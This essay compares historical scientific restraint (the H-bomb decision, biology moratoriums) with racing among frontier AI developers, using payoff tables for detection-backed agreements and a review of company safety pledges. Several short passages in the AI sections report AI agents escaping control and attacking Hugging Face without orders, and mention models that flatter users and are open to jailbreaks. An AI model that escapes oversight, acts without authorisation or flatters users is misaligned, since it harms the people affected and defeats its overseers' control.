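Truman ordered the bomb before anyone knew how to make it. Six months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still stated that it was impossible to tell whether any such weapon was feasible. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. A small fission explosion could then set off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

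Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He said in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", whereas the new design was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue with it. The moral objection applied just as much to a design that worked, so his technical doubts had probably mattered more in 1949 than the majority's language implied, because they made the bomb easier to renounce.

By then Teller had lost patience with Los Alamos, which he thought was too slow and cautious. He left in late 1951 and campaigned for a rival laboratory. Oppenheimer's committee advised against it because Los Alamos was already making progress and a rival would compete for the few people with the right skills. But Lawrence offered a site at Livermore, California, as a branch of his laboratory, and the Air Force backed the plan. The Commission gave way, and Livermore opened in September 1952 under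 Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist. By December the two laboratories were submitting separate annual weapons programmes, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *The Thermonuclear Weapon Test Program* (1952).

Livermore opened too late to speed up the first hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos had already built the device, called Mike, which exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, largely failed. The laboratory later designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, and its supporters credit competition for that and other advances. The rivalry may have improved American weapons, but the hydrogen bomb programme was not failing before Livermore opened.

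### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members included Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war. Bush saw the coming test as the last chance for an agreement like the one Fermi and Rabi had wanted, because no test ban could stop the weapon from existing once one country had exploded a hydrogen bomb. The panel also thought that the fallout might help Soviet scientists work out the design, and that, with the test due three days before the election, a president about to leave office should not bind his successor.

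Bush took his case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme that had so much technical success and political support. By September the panel's members doubted whether they should write a report at all. An office note from the Truman Library (1952) shows that they feared a journalist would get hold of it. When senior officials discussed postponement in October, Robert Lovett, by then defense secretary, reportedly said that they should forget the idea and destroy any papers about it. He was worried about how it would look while Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing officials of treason.

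If the United States had postponed the test and talks had failed, it would have lost some of its lead. In return, the panel could offer only a small chance that Stalin would agree. But officials never properly weighed that chance against the risk, and Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, says that nobody asked Truman to delay the test to allow for talks.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former chief of staff to Congress's atomic energy committee and a strong supporter of the Super, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in April 1954 a three-man board began hearing the case. Most of the charges concerned his left-wing friends in the 1930s and lies he had told security officers during the war, but one was that he had opposed the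 hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

Conant, Lilienthal, Bethe and Fermi testified on Oppenheimer's behalf. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes Fermi as saying that in 1949 he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born". Rabi said that if officials no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, they could stop consulting him. Teller said he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but would feel "more secure" if public matters were in other hands.

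The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, thought that people who advised on strategy should genuinely believe the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy points out that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired. It cited Oppenheimer's character and associations, and said his advice on the hydrogen bomb had played no part.

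That is hard to believe, because the Commission had known about nearly all the associations, and much of the lying, when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and Strauss had voted to clear him. Since then, the political climate had changed and there had been several years of argument about weapons. In 2022 the American government vacated the decision, calling the process flawed. The damage was not limited to Oppenheimer, because other advisers had seen what could happen to someone who argued for restraint. Many physicists shunned Teller for the rest of his life.

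### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

During the meeting in October 1949, Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the Super if the United States did, but not otherwise. He and Conant never gave solid reasons for this hope, and Acheson couldn't understand it.

Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought they were wrong. He wrote that Moscow would have seen American restraint as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes the passage, in which Sakharov defends Teller against his American critics. He thought Teller and Oppenheimer had each been certain of being right, and that both deserved respect.

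The chronology supports him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he joined a group studying the weapon in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision. Moscow had created the group partly because of reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that Fuchs's information was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. The Super then had a low priority at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union was therefore already competing with an American programme that hardly existed, and an American renunciation would have had to overcome that mistake.

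Stalin's wishes mattered more than whether Soviet scientists wanted to hold back. Sakharov had twice turned down invitations to join the atomic project because he preferred fundamental physics, but others did the work. He was a junior scientist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions. His testimony is good evidence of how people in the programme thought, but weaker evidence of how Stalin would have answered a formal offer.

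Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, came to believe that the advisers had been right. His argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) doesn't depend on Soviet goodwill. He supposes that the United States renounced the Super, the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, and the Americans started work only after a Soviet fusion test in August 1953. The Soviet Union did carry out that test, but the bomb was a different and more limited kind of weapon, with a yield of about 400,000 tons of TNT. York compares what actually happened with two alternatives.

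| | First American test of a multi-megaton hydrogen bomb | First comparable Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind. Several years usually pass between a first test and a large stockpile, and the United States could produce weapons faster than the Soviet Union. It also had King, a fission bomb tested in November 1952 with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 yielded about 1.6 million tons. By the two-thirds rule, it would have devastated only a little over twice the area that King could.

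Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time, because the Soviet fusion test came less than a year after Mike. But the two tests were of different kinds of bomb, and *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) notes that the gap between tests of corresponding designs was three years.

York's most probable case has a weaker basis than his worst case. He assumes that Mike helped Soviet scientists by proving that a better design existed, and perhaps through clues in its fallout. Soviet physicists later said they had failed to collect any useful fallout. If they learned little from Mike, they would probably have tested their own bomb at about the same time without it, as in York's worst case. Even then, the United States would have had a large arsenal and a short delay.

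Sakharov says that the Soviet Union would have continued its program, and York assumes the same, so they disagree less than people often suppose. They differ over whether restraint was worth trying. York thought that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might then have agreed to do without the weapon. He put the chance well below even but thought the benefit would be enormous. If the benefit of avoiding the weapon was 50 times the harm from the delay, a chance above 2% would have justified the delay. Sakharov's testimony makes even a 2% chance doubtful under Stalin, but it is little evidence of what Stalin's successors would have accepted after his death in March 1953.

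Bundy finds York's technical argument convincing but thinks it ignores politics. A president who had renounced the weapon and then learned of a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, whatever the true military balance. York also knew the dates of the Soviet tests, while Truman had to decide without them, only months after intelligence estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb had proved badly wrong.

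### How far the comparison with AI goes

The founding of Livermore resembles the splits that produced OpenAI and Anthropic, since people who distrusted an existing laboratory's judgement set up another to do the same work. But one government owned both weapons laboratories and could have closed either. Nobody has that power over all the AI developers, and each has investors who want it to continue. Truman could settle the American side of the question in seven minutes, while a president who wanted to stop AI today would have to stop several companies and then deal with developers abroad.

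The advisers also knew of no civilian use for the Super, and no company was losing sales by waiting. AI developers who stop, by contrast, give up revenue, and their customers may lose better medicines. But two governments raced to build a hydrogen bomb without any market pressure, even though many of its designers hated it, so removing the profit motive from AI would not be enough to end the race.

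Dissent is safer for AI researchers than it was for Oppenheimer. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and warn the public the same day, because the government does not classify most of what he knew. This could change if governments nationalised AI or restricted knowledge of it to a trusted few, as Dean Ball has suggested. Researchers would then need clearances, and officials who already think a slowdown would help China could treat arguing for one as a sign of disloyalty.

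Fermi and Rabi's idea is the most useful precedent for rivals who would hold back only if the other side did, because it made restraint depend on something each side could observe for itself. But a training run leaves no fallout to detect, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or chip monitoring. Stalin's government always refused that kind of intrusion, and a test ban was meant to avoid it. Bush failed in 1952, when the people who would have had to stop already had a working design and a test date, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to agree on a limit later.

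The comparison is weakest on the nature of the danger. Strauss could reasonably say that the hydrogen bomb, which has no aims, was dangerous only because of what people might do with it. Each country's bombs also gave the other a reason not to attack. But AI agents can act without orders, as they did at Hugging Face, and Truman's reason for matching a rival doesn't apply to a system that its own developer can't control.

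## Moratoriums and splits in biology since 1974

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could only advise a government that was free to overrule them. In 1974, biologists who worried about genetic engineering stopped some of their own experiments before any government asked them to. Scientists have since called for restraint in three other areas of biology: making pathogens more dangerous, editing genes that children inherit, and building "mirror" bacteria.

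### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria could then copy this recombinant DNA as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

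In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated and that worthwhile research would have to wait. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique and so had more to lose than most. In *Doomsday*, Time could find no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

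Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was easier to accept because it covered only certain experiments and the letter asked for an international meeting early the following year to decide what to do next.

#### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

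About 150 scientists attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating to sealed laboratories with air locks and showers. It also said that a few experiments should still wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

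The scientists' most useful idea was to work with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand gets past the physical barriers, and one in 100 million can survive outside. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only one in 100 billion will escape and survive. They could therefore make the work much safer without knowing exactly how dangerous it was.

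Some participants thought the rules went too far. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would become law. Others thought the rules were too weak, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who argued in 1976 that nobody could recall a new form of life after releasing it.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had limited the agenda mostly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. They had also invited mainly molecular biologists, although Berg and colleagues acknowledged that these scientists didn't usually study how bacteria survive in nature.

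In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more public approach. It suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, most of them untrained in the field, to study the question. The board heard both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. The scientists at Asilomar had reached much the same conclusion, so they probably had less to fear from public involvement than some of them thought.

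#### How the rules relaxed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. The following year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it as safe, and later destroyed the results. The breach was minor, but it happened during a race to copy the insulin gene.

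Researchers meanwhile tested the fears directly. In one set of experiments, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying a virus's DNA and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement for the guidelines that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

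Money became important mainly after the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, so few investors had a stake in the work when scientists paused it. By the time companies had a large stake, there was also good evidence that most of the work was safe.

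### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. An American advisory panel at first opposed publishing the full studies, partly because terrorists might use them, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*. The panel changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both studies.

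In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, which they extended to a year. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, they stopped their own work. But they used the time to explain the value of the research and let governments review the rules, and most had no doubt that the research should resume. According to Sylvester (2014), *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, 22 virologists announced in 2013 that they were interested in similar research on H7N9, another bird flu virus.

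The argument became more public in July 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and forgotten smallpox samples had turned up. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch organised 18 researchers and public health experts into the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted better tools for weighing risks and benefits (CIDRAP, *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*). The group stated that American laboratories were having more than two incidents a week with regulated pathogens. It wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been fully assessed (Cambridge Working Group, 2014).

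A rival group, Scientists for Science, argued that researchers could do this work safely. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* quotes the group's statement that the benefits "are often unanticipated and accrue over time", which makes them difficult to weigh against risks. Some scientists signed both statements, since a person could think the research valuable and still want it better assessed.

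#### Why the camps did not converge

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity researcher, tried to calculate the risk. They multiplied the yearly chance that somebody in a laboratory would be infected by the chance that the infection would spread around the world:

0.2% × (5% to 60%) = about 0.01% to 0.1%

They concluded that each laboratory doing such work had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier objected that they had used accident rates from ordinary laboratories. Allowing for his own laboratory's extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff, he calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

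Years without an accident would do little to settle this. If ten laboratories worked for ten years and each had a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic every year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no pandemic. Fouchier would also have expected no pandemic, so someone who initially thought the two sides equally likely to be right would afterwards give him about a 53% chance of being right. Scientists learn little from natural pandemics either, because major ones happen only about three times a century. *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* quotes Harvey Fineberg's warning that scientists therefore have a long time to over-interpret each one.

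The two camps also disagreed about what the world would lose if the work stopped. Charles Stack, a member of the Cambridge group, argued in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) that the money would do more good if spent on monitoring natural outbreaks and developing a universal flu vaccine. Virologists replied that they needed these experiments to recognise dangerous strains. A lack of discoveries so far could not prove them wrong, since they expected some benefits to come later.

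A conference like Asilomar might have helped, but Vincent Racaniello, a co-founder of Scientists for Science, expected the Cambridge group to dominate it. He also considered the figure of two incidents a week misleading, according to a listener's notes on Virology Blog's *Scientists for Science*. The scientists who asked for restraint in 1974 were leaders in the research they wanted to stop, but many of the critics in 2014 worked in other fields, so virologists could see the proposal as outsiders trying to close their laboratories.

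#### Government decisions from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, the American government stopped funding research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages, then lifted the pause in December 2017 and promised to review projects case by case. In 2019 its reviewers let Fouchier and Kawaoka resume their work. Critics remained unpersuaded by the assessment and the three-year pause. The Covid-19 pandemic brought the dispute a much larger audience but didn't resolve it, because scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

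President Trump's executive order of May 2025 replaced a stricter review policy that was about to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the earlier policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines for new restrictions had passed and none had appeared.

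The United States Government (2026) finally published its policy on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that might have such results needs approval from an independent review body. Officials may still weigh the value of medical countermeasures, so they will have to judge the benefits that the two camps dispute. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects NIH paused in June 2025 remain suspended until agencies finish their guidance.

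In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomed the ban. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* in Healthcare Purchasing News. The critics have won for now because a sympathetic government controls the grants, but another government could reverse the decision. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded work, which the government acknowledges only new legislation could stop.

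### He Jiankui and edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to attempt such births until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Many laboratories had the skills to edit embryos, but nearly all had held back. He Jiankui's decision fits the unilateralist's curse, because one person who was unusually confident about the benefits could decide for everyone.

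The benefits to the girls were small. Their father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on without gene editing. The risks were serious. As Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, the editing method cuts both strands of DNA and can cause large unintended changes. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced its lead scientist to three years in prison.

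Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans and had not warned the public. Some had privately advised him against going ahead, but he did it anyway. A norm like this works better if people who hear of a planned breach have somebody to report it to.

Scientists who agreed that He Jiankui had done wrong disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019 Paul Berg joined 17 other researchers and ethicists in calling for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited babies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg and chaired the 2018 summit, opposed a formal moratorium because he thought firm rules would be hard to change as the science improved.

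The ban on making edited babies may now be weakening. Hunt reports that about 70 countries prohibit the practice, but also describes new studies in which researchers edited human embryos far more precisely. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, said she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thought it might one day be possible for treating disease. Better methods could resolve the objection that editing is unsafe, but not the fear that parents will use it to design their children. Even the safety question would take a lifetime to settle fully, because some effects on a child might only appear late in life.

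Investors have also become interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three startups considered embryo editing in 2025, and that about 100 people met in Berkeley that June, partly to connect investors with companies. One of the startups has closed, but its co-founder Cathy Tie has since started Origin Genomics. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that the new company wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. Most couples at risk can already have a healthy child by testing several embryos and choosing one without the disease, so only a few families would need editing.

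### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some scientists had begun working towards it out of curiosity and because drugs made from mirror molecules can last longer.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so people, animals and plants might be unable to fight off mirror bacteria. Natural viruses and many predators might not stop them from spreading through the environment. The 38 scientists who wrote the paper stressed that their analysis was uncertain, but they could not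 rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. They estimated that the ability to build a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

Some of the authors were giving up their own goal of building a mirror cell, which Kate Adamala and John Glass had started working on around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they call themselves passionate defenders of free research and describe mirror life as an exception. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* adds that the authors included recipients of a $3 million government grant to design and build mirror cells. Most of the group had initially doubted that the risks were serious.

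They could change their minds more easily because they would lose little by doing so. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the group recommended no new limits on that research. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, has objected that fear of a distant danger could still hold back such work, though he mainly opposes broad restrictions.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the response to mirror life up to late September 2026. A UNESCO ethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and the American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms in a footnote. No binding global ban exists, and scientists disagree about how early work towards a mirror bacterium should stop, because the same methods also help with useful research. Think Global Health argues that self-restraint is not enough and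 that governments should act before the technology is ready.

Nobody appears to have broken the agreement on mirror bacteria, but the technology to build one does not yet exist. The agreement will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap, and Amodei has warned that powerful AI could make that happen sooner.

### What made agreement possible, and whether AI has it

| | What people lose by holding back | Who could do the work | Money at stake | Whether experience could show that the fear was mistaken |
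|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of valuable research | Many laboratories | Little in 1974 | Yes, through tests with weakened bacteria |
| More dangerous pathogens | Disputed | A few specialised laboratories | Mostly public grants | Hardly, because accidents are rare |
| Heritable gene editing | Little for most families | Many laboratories | Little in 2018, more now | Partly, though lifelong effects take decades to see |
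| Mirror life | Little | Nobody yet | Little | Not fully without creating it |
| Superintelligence | Possibly cures and great wealth | A few companies today | Enormous | Only partly before someone builds it |

Scientists agreed to pause recombinant DNA work because the pause was short and they could test their fears safely. They largely agreed not to build mirror life, even though they couldn't fully test their fears, because they had little to gain from building it. They remained divided over pathogen research because virologists thought the work was valuable and neither side could produce decisive evidence about the risk. These are only four cases, but they suggest that people can agree to hold back if they give up little by doing so or if experiments can soon show whether it is necessary.

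Neither condition holds for superintelligence. Its supporters expect enormous benefits, which a long pause would delay. Tests of current models may not show how models with much greater capabilities would act. OpenAI's agents also worked out how to escape, which weakened bacteria can't do.

The small number of frontier AI developers is more encouraging, but mainly for enforcement. Pathogen research also involved few laboratories, which did not help the two camps agree but did make a decision easier to enforce, because most of the laboratories needed government grants. AI companies raise their money privately, so governments would have to restrict them by law or control their chips. If training costs fell far enough, one confident person could ignore everyone else, as in embryo editing.

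AI resembles recombinant DNA and mirror life in that some of the strongest warnings come from people who do the work. Unlike Berg or Adamala, most of them are still building what they warn about. Supporters of a moratorium propose giving up superintelligence but keeping specialised AI for science and medicine, which is similar to the mirror-life bargain. More people would accept this if specialised tools could provide most of the benefits, as chemistry can for mirror molecules. Rivals could investigate whether they can without building superintelligence, but they would still have to decide which general-purpose research leads too close to it.

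## What rivals can agree on while they disagree about the goal

Rival AI developers could agree to hold back without sharing a goal, as long as each expected to do better that way. The hard part is trusting the others to keep the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had.

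### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to hold back while safety work catches up. The invented figures below show how good each developer expects the result to be on a scale from 0 to 100, with the first developer's figure listed first.

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 75 |
| First races | 75, 10 | 30, 30 |

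Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 75 instead of 60 if the other doesn't race, and 30 instead of 10 if the other does. So both race and get 30, although both would prefer 60. Exchanging promises doesn't change this, because a developer that expected its rival to keep its promise would gain by breaking its own.

Now suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a secret racer early enough for the other developer to start racing too, which leaves both with 30. Cheating on a rival that holds back is then worth

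30p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 45p

This is less than 60 once p is above one in three. If p is 80%, the payoffs become:

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 39 |
| First races | 39, 26 | 30, 30 |

Each developer now does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to race if its rival races. The developers therefore still need some trust, though much less than before. With an 80% chance of detection, each should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 16% chance that the other will. With a 50% chance of detection, that threshold rises to 57%.

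A developer that might pull permanently ahead is harder to restrain. If self-improvement raised the value of racing alone from 75 to 95, inspectors would need a 54% chance of catching a developer that raced, up from 33%, to deter it. They would also have to catch it before its lead became unbeatable. A moral trade between the developers would help by making restraint worth more to both.

### Promises that one company makes by itself

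In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

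In the language of the race models, a company that kept this promise would have very low enmity, at least towards rivals it trusted. But OpenAI alone would decide which rivals shared its values and how likely they were to succeed. No rival could demand its help, and once OpenAI had taken investors' money, those investors had good reason to object to it helping a rival.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company's structure gave it good incentives. The clause is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman neither mentioned the charter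 nor withdrew it, so the clause's status is unclear. He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the clause.

A possible reason appears on his personal blog, where earlier that month he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. Someone who believes this would hesitate to help any single project finish first, however careful it was.

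#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required stricter safeguards for its own models as they became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

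Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post that day. It had found its capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a slower laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to build some safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state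 hackers as "currently not possible".

Some promises in the new policy depend on what competitors do. "Highly capable" in the policy currently means able to compress two years of AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
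| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

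The old pledge would have hurt Anthropic most in the situation in the last row, which is probably also the most likely one. The condition in the second row is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only 59%.

Promising to hold back if others do makes sense in the game with inspectors, but Anthropic would have to judge its rivals' precautions, often from poor evidence. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regrets the loss of firm commitments but thinks it better to abandon them openly than to break them quietly later. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether earlier descriptions of such policies had ever promised a pause while rivals carried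 on. If supporters could not agree on what the pledge required, competitors had little reason to rely on it.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company can hold back alone even after dropping a general promise to do so. But rivals cannot plan around a delay they had no reason to expect.

#### Promises with an outside enforcer

When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained enforceable safety commitments from it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover how OpenAI tests and supervises unreleased models and how soon it resumes training after an incident.

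California also sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the harm, and OpenAI can contest the claims. But a state can ask a court to make a company change its behaviour, which no rival could do under the charter.

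### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be aligned as well as its own or better. But it found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting developers' instructions above users', but weaker at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Models from both companies tended to flatter users.

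The exercise is good evidence that rivals can find each other's faults, and that a company will sometimes publish results that favour its rival. A second set of tests is most useful if it catches faults the first set misses. If each company's tests missed 30% of faults independently, only 9% would get past both. In practice, the two sets would tend to miss the same faults, so more than 9% would get through.

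Both companies tested only publicly available models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later were still in testing, so an exchange like this would not have covered them. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is the broadest agreement among people at rival companies. When it launched on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck lists Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

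The signatories described the commitment problem, writing that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). As Mowshowitz emphasises in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wanted the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

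This is why people with such different aims could sign. Someone who wants to stop and someone who expects never to need a slowdown can both support building brakes. Zhao signed in July, and in September his chief executive, Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Those positions are compatible, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many people would agree to use the brakes.

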